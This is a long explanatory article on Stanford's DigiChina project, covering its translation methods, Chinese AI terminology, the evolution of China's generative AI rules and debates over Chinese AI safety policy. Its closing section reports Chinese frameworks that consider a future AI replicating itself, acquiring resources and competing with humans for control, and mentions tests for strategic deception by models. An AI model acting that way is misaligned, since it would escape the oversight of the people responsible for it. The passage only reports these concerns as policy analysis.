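# Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the DigiChina Project, 2019 to 2026

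## The Stanford program, DigiChina and how the translations are made

The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG) at Stanford University studies how artificial intelligence, quantum computing and other new technologies change the power of states and the risks between them. Andrew Grotto founded it in 2019. He had been senior director for cybersecurity policy in the White House under Barack Obama and Donald Trump, according to the program's *GTG People* page. The current projects GTG lists also cover subjects besides China. AI for Peace studies what it would take to bring AI to countries at every level of development. The Future of Decision-Making Project studies what happens to human judgment and accountability when machines shape decisions in defense or in a crisis. GTG also holds an annual conference on technology and geopolitics in East Asia, particularly semiconductor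 supply chains, and runs "Track II" dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials of different countries.

DigiChina, the program's project on China, translates Chinese laws, draft regulations and speeches on technology into English, publishes them free with notes, and asks specialists to comment on them. Graham Webster, the editor-in-chief, wants debates about China to start from the documents. He thinks phrases like "AI arms race" or "decoupling" can be useful but tend to presuppose the answer.

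### From New America to Stanford

DigiChina is two years older than GTG. Webster described its origins in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from before the November 2020 US election. It began as an informal collaboration among people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities who wanted to explain Chinese legal and bureaucratic language to those who could not read it. They then approached the think tank New America, which became the project's home in 2017. Webster was at Yale Law School's China center when the others brought him in. Another cofounder, Rogier Creemers, teaches at Leiden University in the Netherlands, and the Leiden Asia Centre there became a partner.

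The move to Stanford took more than two years. On June 6, 2019, the day GTG launched, New America (2019) announced that the two organizations would run DigiChina jointly. Stanford has published all new work since March 2021. In October 2021, Stanford republished the archive back to 2017, and New America posted a notice directing readers there for any later revisions.

GTG has also moved, though only within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. It began in the institute's Cyber Policy Center, and Grotto and the program were still there on November 17, 2022, according to the agenda of the center's *Transatlantic Summit* (2022). By the time the institute announced that Colin Kahl would become its director on January 1, 2026, it was describing GTG as part of the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The date of the move is not public. Kahl, a former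 under secretary of defense for policy, had been GTG's faculty director, and GTG's website lists Kahl and Grotto as its leaders.

DigiChina's early funding came from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a venture of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. By 2020 the Ford Foundation had made a grant that Webster expected to sustain the project for two years, and DigiChina still names Ford as its major funder. The editorial staff is small, and DigiChina's *People* page lists only Webster and the editor-at-large, Johanna Costigan. Outside contributors do much of the work. By 2020 more than 40 people had taken part, and the project had published more than 80 translations and analyses.

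DigiChina published six issues of its newsletter between January and August 2023, two in 2024, and two in the first five months of 2025. Its website also has a lexicon from October 2025, a brief on Chinese open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download) from December 2025, and expert comments on China's new five-year plan from March 2026. If these are representative, DigiChina now publishes a handful of pieces a year, so it is not a complete record of Chinese technology policy.

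### From Chinese text to English page

DigiChina seems to choose documents more by subject than by legal rank. It has translated finished laws and official speeches, but also drafts that regulators put out for comment and, in one case, an unofficial privacy bill by two scholars. It also uses translations by others. For Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech on AI to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, DigiChina worked from an English version by Ben Murphy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

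One example shows the rest of the process. On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and public AI services, published draft rules on generative AI (the draft Measures). The next day, DigiChina announced an English text in its newsletter, *Translation* by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023). The page lists the four translators in random order. Webster consulted a rival version from China Law Translate while editing the text.

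The translators put their own additions in square brackets. For example, where the draft requires AI companies to submit a security assessment, the Chinese text gives only a generic title for the recipient, and a bracket identifies it as the CAC. The full Chinese text follows the English, with links to its source and to an archived copy. Readers can use it to check inconsistent wording in the translation. The translators write "state cyberspace and information department" in Article 6 and "state cybersecurity and informatization department" in Article 7, which someone reading only the English could take for two agencies. The Chinese term is 国家网信部门 in both articles.

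Longer translation notes go back to the project's first year. In September 2017 the Party journal *Qiushi* carried an essay from the CAC on Xi's plan to make China a "cyber superpower". Kania, Sacks and colleagues, in *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*, marked the essay's difficult terms with asterisks and explained them in an appendix. DigiChina later published a separate entry on "cyber superpower" (网络强国) that discusses the strengths and weaknesses of that translation and compares it with alternatives.

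For some documents, DigiChina also runs a Forum, in which invited specialists each comment briefly. Contributors may choose their own English translations of Chinese terms, and they do not always agree. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the five-year plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports that the plan would explore "artificial general intelligence", the humanlike AI that American laboratories say they are building. Costigan points out that the plan's term, 通用人工智能, translates as "general-purpose" AI, which emphasizes how many uses a tool has. The choice of translation affects whether Beijing appears to be joining a race with Silicon Valley or looking for a more versatile product.

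### Two hard terms: 安全 and 自主可控

In notes to DigiChina's May 2025 *Forum* on the Politburo session, Webster discusses two expressions common in Chinese AI policy. One is 安全 (*ānquán*), which covers both "safety" and "security".

English writing on AI tends to separate safety from security. Safety usually means that a system should not harm people through its own faults or unintended behavior. Security is about attackers, spies and, when a government uses the word, threats to the state. Xi asked for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina had translated this phrase in 2018, after an earlier Politburo session on AI, as "secure, reliable, and controllable". In the 2025 Forum, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, used "safe" instead of "secure". In a footnote, Webster accepts either word and adds that the right English is "rarely perfect, and varies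 by context".

Wagner and Zhou argued that Xi had repeated an old formula, and the Chinese phrase had not changed. But their 2025 English translation differs from DigiChina's 2018 version, and the difference could suggest that Beijing's worries had shifted from hackers and foreign suppliers to dangerous machines.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a 2024 draft national standard, has both "Cybersecurity" and "Basic Safety Requirements" in its English title, and both "security" and "safety" translate 安全. According to CSET's summary, the standard is mainly meant to stop AI systems from generating content that the Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power. Someone who knows the phrase "AI safety" from American laboratories would expect something quite different. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly treats a pledge on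 人工智能安全, signed by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies in December 2024, as a case of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western concerns.

Writing "security" everywhere would mislead in the other direction. CSET (2025) reports that a related technical document lists more than 30 risks, and some of them, like algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, have little to do with protecting the state. Some translators now use both words. Ding joins them with a slash in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, and by October 2025 DigiChina was also writing "safe/secure". The slash is clumsy, but it makes readers check what a document regulates before they decide what its drafters are worried about.

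The other expression is 自主可控 (*zìzhǔ kěkòng*), which describes the AI hardware and software that Xi wants China to build. DigiChina generally translates the first half, 自主, as "independent" or "indigenous", and Webster thinks it clearly means free of problematic foreign dependence or interference. "Indigenous" emphasizes a product's origin and so suggests a government that wants to favor its own industry, while "independent" suggests one that fears someone abroad will cut it off, which is closer to Webster's gloss.

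That fear is older than the American controls on chip exports. Webster testified to a US congressional commission that even before Edward Snowden's disclosures of US surveillance in 2013, commentators had singled out eight American suppliers, including Cisco, Intel and Microsoft, and talk of "de-Ciscoization" had begun.

"Controllable" is probably the half of 自主可控 that more people misread. Here it refers to who controls the supply and the equipment, though in an English text about AI it sounds like a promise that humans will stay in charge of the machine. Brookings (2021) cites leaders of China's industry ministry who stress that foreign network technology tends not to be "controllable" and conclude that China must build its own. The same two characters, 可控, also end Xi's phrase about safe or secure AI, where they seem to describe how a system behaves.

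Contributors to the 2025 Forum use "controllability" in both senses. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, pairs it with "self-reliance" as a reaction to pressures such as US-led chip controls. Costigan uses it when discussing the fear of a superhuman intelligence that the Party could not govern. Xi's sentence about "independent and controllable" AI concerns high-end chips and basic software, so it is a mistake to read the translated phrase as a statement about losing control of AI.

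### A lexicon and a guide to a law

自主 also appears in DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), an article on the Chinese vocabulary for "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. In 自主代理, "autonomous agent", 自主 means independence from a human operator rather than from foreign suppliers.

Besides translating documents, DigiChina collected the competing Chinese terms for an AI "agent" and sorted them into two families. Terms built on 代理 (*dàilǐ*) suggest a proxy or representative acting on another's behalf, while those built on 智能体 (*zhìnéngtǐ*), literally "intelligent entity", present the system as an actor in its own right. The difference could matter for liability, since a proxy implies a principal who answers for it, although DigiChina does not make that argument. Usage was still unsettled. A 2024 report from the China Academy of Information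 and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed think tank, used 智能体 alongside 智能代理 ("intelligent agent") and sometimes added the English word "agent" for clarity.

The lexicon then goes through CAICT's reports and standards, because in October 2025 China had no regulation specifically for agents. That part was soon out of date, because on May 8, 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a joint policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes it as the first policy to treat agents as a distinct subject of governance. The policy covers security, technical standards and adoption by industry, according to Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026).

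A third kind of output collects material on a single law. DigiChina's *Topic Guide* (2021) to the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main privacy statute, was published just before the law took effect on November 1, 2021. It links to English translations of four successive versions: the scholars' draft of October 2019, the first public draft of October 2020, the second of April 2021, and the final text that the legislature's standing committee passed on August 20, 2021. Readers can compare them to see what the drafters added, dropped or softened over two years. The guide also links to related rules, including some on sending data abroad, and to analysis, including an article on how the law would apply to the Chinese state itself and an interview with the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua about the law's history, which spans more than fifteen years. NPC Observer, a site that follows China's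 legislature, recommends the guide on its page about the law, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*.

### What published texts leave out

Webster said in the 2020 interview that China's political system is often opaque, but that a great deal is public for anyone who reads Chinese. People in Washington, Webster said, often insist that nobody can know what China is doing on technology policy because it is all secret. The privacy law, which went through two years of public drafts, supports Webster's point, and so do the draft Measures. On the day the CAC posted them, anyone could see what it wanted from AI companies, including the fines of between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

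The text of a rule cannot show how officials will use it, and DigiChina has published some of the best evidence of this. Its *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) describes the case of the ride-hailing company DiDi. On July 2, 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review and suspended DiDi's registration of new users. The rules then in force did not appear to require such a review for a foreign share listing. Eight days later, the CAC proposed a rule that would. More than a year later, it fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security. Even the most careful reader of the published rules would not have foreseen this, and could not have learned afterwards exactly which legal provisions DiDi had broken.

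The same article explains why the CAC is so hard to understand. It is a single office with two names, one as a Communist Party organ and one as a government regulator. The government side began in 2011 as an internet office within the state's propaganda apparatus. In 2014 it merged with the staff of a Party cybersecurity group under Xi, and that group became a full commission in 2018. Three laws passed between 2016 and 2021 gave the CAC wide powers over cybersecurity, data and privacy. It does not publish its internal structure, its budget or the annual disclosure report that ordinary agencies must publish. It is unclear whether a company can sue it. As of August 2022, there was no public report of any meeting of the commission above it.

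DigiChina worked out much of this from small details. In a 2018 government notice that lists state bodies with bullet points, the CAC appears without a bullet. The CAC's website alternates between a Party banner and a state one, and official biographies of its director list his Party posts first. Even such skillful reading of documents could not establish how the CAC makes decisions.

The supply of documents is also getting less reliable. CSET reported in December 2025 that China's standards body now often holds back the full text of new generative AI standards for months. Of three standards that China finalized in April 2025, one became public two months later, and CSET had not found the full text of the other two by December 19. For those two, CSET could offer only translations of drafts from April 2024. It finished the translations in October and November 2025, after the final versions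 had replaced the drafts. CSET also questions how far Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to build new models.

None of these warnings is directed at DigiChina by name, and there seems to be no published criticism of the project itself. The warnings apply to anyone who infers policy from official documents, including CSET. The obvious remedy is to ask people in China directly, but researchers who do so through surveys and interviews say in Tech Policy Press' *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* that the limits on what they can ask keep changing.

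## China's generative AI rules and whether they hold developers back

The CAC already had two sets of rules for AI services when it published the draft Measures in April 2023. One, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, such as those behind short-video feeds and search rankings. The other took effect in January 2023 and covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people.

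The 2022 rules introduced algorithm filing. Companies must carry out a security assessment, register their algorithm with the CAC and disclose information about it if their service has "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", the official terms for anything that could spread opinions or organize people. The deep synthesis rules extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules for the law firm Han Kun.

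### What the draft asked of developers

In Huang and colleagues' English translation, the draft Measures applied to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and to services for the public (Article 2). Output had to be "true and accurate" and reflect the "Socialist Core Values" (Article 4). Article 5 made a provider responsible for its product's output as if it had produced the content itself. This included companies that only sell access to a model through a programming interface (API) for other companies to build apps with.

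Before launch, every service offered to the public needed a security assessment and an algorithm filing (Article 6). Under Article 7, training data could not infringe intellectual property, and using personal information required the person's consent or another legal basis. The provider also had to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had to, besides filtering it out, retrain the model or do something equivalent within three months so that it would not happen again (Article 15).

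A provider that refused to correct a violation could be fined up to about $15,000 if no other law set a penalty (Article 20). The CAC could also suspend or end its service, which a large company would have feared far more.

### What the Forum expected

In DigiChina's Forum *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, published the same month, Webster asked specialists whether companies could comply and still offer compelling services. Several doubted they could.

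Helen Toner, then at CSET and on OpenAI's board, was most worried about Article 7. Developers scrape much of their training data from the web, and its copyright status is often unclear. Toner thought the rule might force Chinese teams to build better data filters, which could give them an edge, but that they would more likely struggle to assemble datasets big enough to keep up with foreign competitors. Toner also found Article 5 appealingly simple but impractical, because it held the original developer liable even for another company's decisions about how to design an app.

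Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected to the draft's "true and accurate" requirement. Language models learn patterns in text and have no separate test for truth. Chen thought a strict accuracy rule might discourage companies from bringing products to market, or make them spend more than Western rivals on moderating data and output. The draft also did not define truth, so it was unclear whether an accurate but incomplete answer would pass.

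Caroline Meinhardt, a former student editor, read the draft as a sign that Beijing was ready to crack down on mass data collection. The draft's consent and disclosure rules called web scraping into question, and Meinhardt could not see how companies would commit to changing their training data whenever someone asked them to remove personal information. It was unclear how strictly the CAC would enforce the rules, but it would have a powerful way to shut down a service.

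Rogier Creemers focused more on where the rules would push companies than on the burden they imposed. Baidu had announced partnerships for its chatbot Ernie with carmakers and makers of household goods, and Creemers pointed out that people don't usually ask a car or an appliance for relationship advice. He expected Chinese services to become more task-specific than ChatGPT, with government support for uses such as health care and education in poor rural areas. Zac Haluza similarly thought developers might aim for regulatory "safe zones" like industrial and administrative tools.

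China's censors were used to blocking websites and searching for forbidden words, but Paul Triolo thought keywords would not work on a chatbot that composes a new answer to every question. Companies would have to build "political alignment" into the model through their choice of data and human feedback on its answers. If they overdid it, the answers would become predictable and dull. Triolo also doubted that the CAC's content regulators had the technical skill to supervise this.

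Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noticed that little in the draft was new. It covered almost the same kinds of output as the deep synthesis rules, with "code" in place of "virtual scenes". The CAC had written those rules with deepfakes in mind, before ChatGPT was released. Sheehan said that regulating one application at a time creates a "whack-a-mole" problem, whereas the EU's AI Act covers most applications at once. But the CAC could write the new draft so quickly because it could reuse tools it had already built, above all algorithm filing.

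### From the draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on July 10, 2023. China Law Translate produced the usual English translation of the final version. DigiChina links to it, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces it in full. The table compares that translation with DigiChina's translation of the draft.

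| Subject | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public only, with an explicit exemption for organizations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service (Art. 4) |
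| Responsibility for output | Provider responsible as producer, including API providers (Art. 5) | The same, plus a service agreement between provider and user (Arts. 9 and 22) |
| Quality of training data | Provider must "ensure" it (Art. 7) | Provider must take "effective measures" to increase it (Art. 7) |
| Copyright and personal data in training | No infringing content; consent or another legal basis (Art. 7) | No infringement of others' rights; consent or another legal basis (Art. 7) |
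| Assessment and filing | All public services (Art. 6) | Only services that could influence opinion or mobilize people (Art. 17) |
| Forbidden output | Retraining or similar within three months (Art. 15) | Removal, correction and a report to regulators, with no fixed deadline (Art. 14) |
| Penalties | Fine, suspension or termination (Art. 20) | Suspension, with no separate fine (Art. 21) |

A few of the differences come only from translation. For example, DigiChina translates 真实性 in Article 7 of the draft as "veracity", while China Law Translate uses "truth". In China Law Translate's version of the final Article 19, providers must explain the "models" of their training data to inspectors. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng's comparison for the Future of Privacy Forum, instead uses "scale", which matches the draft's word, 规模.

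The change from "ensure" to "effective measures" is substantive. Sun and Zeng describe it as a move from judging the outcome to judging the provider's conduct. It met Chen's objection and the hardest part of Toner's, because developers no longer have to guarantee that billions of scraped sentences are accurate. Meinhardt's concern about personal data still applied because the wording of the consent rule barely changed, although Sun and Zeng point out that the CAC dropped a ban on profiling users based on what they type.

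Toner objected to Article 5, but a company that offers an API still counts as a provider. It can now set out rights and duties in a service agreement, though Sun and Zeng don't think it can shift all of its liability that way.

Toner had also wondered why Article 2 seemed to cover research when the later articles dealt only with providers. The final text exempts research that doesn't involve offering a service to the public. This may have been more a clarification than a concession. The Chinese of the draft, 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品,面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的, can be read as describing anyone who develops or uses generative AI products *to serve the public*. DigiChina's translation, which Toner worked on, puts an "and" between the two clauses, which makes research a separate item. If the narrower reading is right, part of the inconsistency Toner noticed came from the translation.

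Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan of the law firm Covington & Burling had asked whether "the public" included business customers. The exemption only partly answers this. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports internal use by companies and the supply of AI from one such company to another.

Sun and Zeng attribute many of the changes to comments from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. They also note that the final text gives the CAC a less prominent role and leaves the promotion of AI to other agencies. They understate Article 14 by writing that it merely requires providers to stop, take down and report illegal content. It also requires providers to correct the problem through measures such as retraining.

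### How filing and enforcement have worked

By September 4, 2023, three weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to serve the public. The CAC now requires a national filing for a service with its own model, and registration with a local CAC office for an app that calls an already filed model through an API. The app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

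China had 748 filed generative AI services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 and 955 as of October 31, 2026. That means 497 services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

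These numbers show that the filing requirement no longer limits the market to a few services, if it ever did, but they don't show how much it burdens developers. The CAC's notices list the services that got through and omit how many it turned away, how long the others waited and what they had to change. A small company that gave up halfway would not appear in them.

There is even less public information on enforcement. In July 2026 the CAC reported on the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The Chinese verb translated here as "dealt with", 处置, could cover anything from a warning to a ban.

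Still, 14,000 is more than six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by the end of October. Unless the CAC counts products very differently in the two totals, most of the offenders were outside the filing system. So the companies that file may not be the ones that enforcement affects most.

### Which forecasts had a test

Toner's forecast about datasets was not tested, because the duty it concerned, to guarantee the quality of training data, never took effect. Chinese developers have since built very large models. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), mentioned trillion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Moonshot at a press conference covered in ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). These models make it hard to argue that the softened rule starves developers of data, but they are little evidence of what the original rule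 would have done. The same applies to Chen's warning about accuracy.

The areas covered by the surviving parts of Article 7 still draw a complaint from inside China. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) says AI legislation should first address the flow of data, algorithms and computing power, including the lawful use of training data and who owns data. Zhi thinks rules are scarcest, and the constraint on industry greatest, in this area. Toner and Meinhardt had worried that rules were too demanding, but Zhi's complaint is that developers have too few rules to know where they stand.

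The Chinese government is still working on its AI rules. On November 26, 2026, the National Data Administration asked for comments on draft guidance about AI data rules that would bar companies from infringing privacy, trade secrets or copyright, according to Caiwen's *国家数据局：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益* (2026).

Creemers's forecast mostly failed, even though the political censorship and industrial policy it rested on both continued. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, up 141.7 percent in a year, according to *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026). That figure does not show what people use it for, and industrial use may have grown quickly as well. But in July 2026 new rules took effect for AI services that interact with people in a human-like way, which regulators probably would not have needed if Chinese AI had been confined to products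 such as cars and toasters.

Haluza's argument was better supported, because the final Article 2 exempted AI that companies develop and use without offering it to the public. It is less clear whether developers moved toward this kind of AI because of the rules or because businesses wanted the products anyway.

The ban on politically forbidden content also survived, so Triolo's doubts were tested too. Sun and Zeng note that filings usually go together with a security assessment, which suggests that more than 1,200 services have met the CAC's standard. Triolo was probably too pessimistic about the agency's ability to run such a system. He may well have been right that keywords would not be enough, but filing totals can't show whether he was, or how many answers the training made worse. The 6 million deletions show that plenty of unwanted content still gets out, though the CAC did not say how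 much of it came from chatbots with a filing.

### One application at a time

Sheehan's account has held up best. The CAC has kept adding rules for particular uses, some of them on subjects it had already regulated. The draft Measures required providers to label generated images and video under the deep synthesis rules, and the Interim Measures repeated this. Separate labeling rules followed in 2025. In February 2026 regulators were cracking down on false information without AI labels, according to Merits & Tree. The rules on human-like services came five months later. A company with a talking companion app could now fall under four sets of AI rules at once, in addition to the privacy law.

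The CAC's filing procedure is one example of a reusable tool. The CAC set it up under the Interim Measures and used it for all 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026, including one human-like service and three that run on phones.

Chinese lawyers now describe this as a strength. In the same Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin of Peking University Law School says China's experience with social media, online games and e-commerce produced "reusable" (可复用) governance tools. Sheehan wrote something very similar in 2023. Zhi adds that industries differ too much for a single law to be precise, and that a comprehensive law written too early could end up as empty principles.

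### The AI Law

China has nevertheless been planning such a law since 2023, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that it would work toward one. That August a CASS team led by Zhou Hui published its own proposal, and DigiChina held a Forum on it. Concordia AI organized the English translation. DigiChina warned that it had not edited the translation for accuracy, so this text was checked less than the draft Measures.

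The main feature of the proposal was a "negative list". Developers would need a government permit for anything on the list and only a filing for everything else. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and Mingli Shi both pointed out that the effect on innovation would depend on what went on the list, which the scholars had not specified. A long or vague list could hold developers back more than the Interim Measures do.

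The scholars also wanted a National AI Office. Shi compared the existing situation to the Chinese saying about nine dragons governing the water, which describes several authorities claiming the same job. China's privacy law had given the CAC a coordinating role, but enforcement was still spread over several agencies. Shi thought a new office would only add to the overlap unless it had its own powers, including some taken from existing agencies.

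Qiheng Chen thought the scholars' proposal improved on the Interim Measures in how it divided duties between a model's developer and the maker of an app built on it, the point that had bothered Toner. The Interim Measures treat both as providers. The proposal gave most duties to the company that markets the final product and asked the model's developer to help, for instance by explaining the algorithm. Chen's main criticism was that it made no allowance for open-source models, whose developers may be researchers who can't afford continuing compliance.

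Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, worried about overlap with existing filing and assessment duties. Johanna Costigan was more favorable and thought clear obligations could help business as well as safety. Wang Jun, one of the drafters, had similarly argued that consumer distrust was limiting the industry's growth.

None of this is law yet. The State Council again listed a draft AI Law in its 2024 plan, Geopolitechs (2024) reported, but the legislature planned only more research on the subject for 2025, according to MLex. In its 2026 plan, the legislature directs the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting but does not say whether it will review the result.

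In October 2026 the Party commission above the CAC used a new five-year plan to call for "basic" legislation on AI, according to Cheng's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发* (2026). On November 3 an NDRC official promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

The scholars have kept revising their model law, and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* keeps the negative list. It is unclear whether their work will matter. When Webster introduced the Forum, he recalled that CASS scholars had drafted a privacy law in 2005, sixteen years before China passed one, and that little of their text appeared in the final law. Algorithm filing looks more likely to last. Zhi wants to move it from agency rules into higher-level law to give it more authority.

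## Whether Chinese leaders' talk of AI safety signals a change of policy

China's rules on public AI services mostly govern what chatbots may tell users. Since 2025, Chinese leaders have also talked about the danger that very capable systems could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. DigiChina's contributors disagree about whether this talk signals a change of policy. The best test is whether the companies that build the models have new duties.

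### CnAISDA

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. A year later, an international network of such institutes started with ten members, not including China. Shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared online. The official list of summit side events described it as the Chinese equivalent of a safety institute.

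In DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), Caroline Meinhardt and Graham Webster collected the little public information available about CnAISDA. Its website was only in English and had many dead links. The site listed eight member institutions, including Tsinghua University, the state think tank CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and ten experts whose roles were unclear. CnAISDA had no director. Its stated purpose was to represent China in dealings with foreign institutes, and Meinhardt and Webster saw it as an attempt to have China included in international discussions. They could not establish why China had been missing from the network. China's bureaucracy may have been slow, or the organizers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners.

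Four months later, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie study based on dozens of interviews, confirmed CnAISDA's international role and found few signs of a domestic one. CnAISDA did not test frontier models (the most capable ones) and was not set up to do so. Some of its members tested models, but they already did so before they joined. CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

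The people involved were a better reason to take CnAISDA seriously. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. Xue Lan, another of its experts, advises the State Council. Singer and colleagues thought this group was genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed it mainly to take part in international talks.

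They suggested the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The result was mixed, judging by their follow-up article in AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Companies renewed their December 2024 safety pledge under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek did not join this time. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a plan for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. They looked at dangers that Chinese researchers had rarely studied, such as strategic deception by a model, and ran the tests with the British institute's software. CnAISDA still had no staff or budget.

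### The Politburo session of April 2025

About every six weeks, the Politburo holds a "collective study session" on a single policy issue. One or more outside experts lecture and Xi gives a speech, as CSET's translator explains in a note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The session of April 25, 2025 was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. Xinhua reported that Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunity. He called for faster work on laws and for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

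In DigiChina's Forum on the session, Scott Singer called this Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date. Singer thought the specific measures signaled "imminent regulatory action" and that CnAISDA was gaining influence. He also traced Xi's description of AI as a public good for humanity to a statement that Chinese and Western scientists had issued in Venice in 2024. That part of the argument is weak because the scientists had called AI *safety* a global public good, while Xi applied the phrase to AI itself and went on to talk about helping developing countries build up their technology.

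Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new, and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for such a high-level document. But they found precedents for most of the rest. The Party had promised a system for overseeing AI safety in 2024. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 already referred to similar monitoring and response mechanisms. Wagner and Zhou concluded that Xi had given existing priorities more emphasis without changing their direction. He had not named any particular risk, and they could not tell whether the speech would speed up the work of standards bodies that already had detailed plans.

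Helen Toner was struck that Xi was not reported to have mentioned generative AI, language models or agents, which had all become major subjects since the 2018 session. He was also not reported to have mentioned AGI or superintelligence. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an "old-school" specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner thought the leadership was aware of newer systems, since regulators were writing rules for them, but had chosen not to make them central to its message.

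Johanna Costigan thought Beijing would tolerate and even promote AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. On that view, more talk of risk would not mean less enthusiasm for building powerful systems.

Over the following year, events fit Wagner and Zhou's reading better than Singer's. Guidelines on AI agents had been described as "imminent", but regulators did not issue them until May 2026.

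### Xi at the World AI Conference

Xi gave the keynote at the next World AI Conference, in July 2026, his first in-person appearance there. This time outsiders could study a public speech instead of a summary.

In DigiChina's Forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed to Xi's use of the term 失控 (*shīkòng*), "loss of control", in his speech. He had raised the subject in January when discussing future technologies in general, but this was his first known mention of it as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati doubted that he meant what safety researchers call alignment risk, the danger that a model will pursue goals its makers did not intend. "Control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, and an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech linked human control of AI to preserving human judgment and power.

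Arcesati did find one hint that Xi was worried about the models themselves. Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary" (内生和衍生) risks, and inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design.

Chinese regulators had already been more explicit. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024, did not rule out a future AI that replicates itself, acquires outside resources and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 edition added a scenario in which a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence comes before this. Both scenarios are close to what alignment researchers worry about. Xi may have meant something broader, but his own officials knew the technical meaning of the term he used. The science ministry's 2021 ethics norms already contained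 almost the same words as his demand that AI "always remain under human control".

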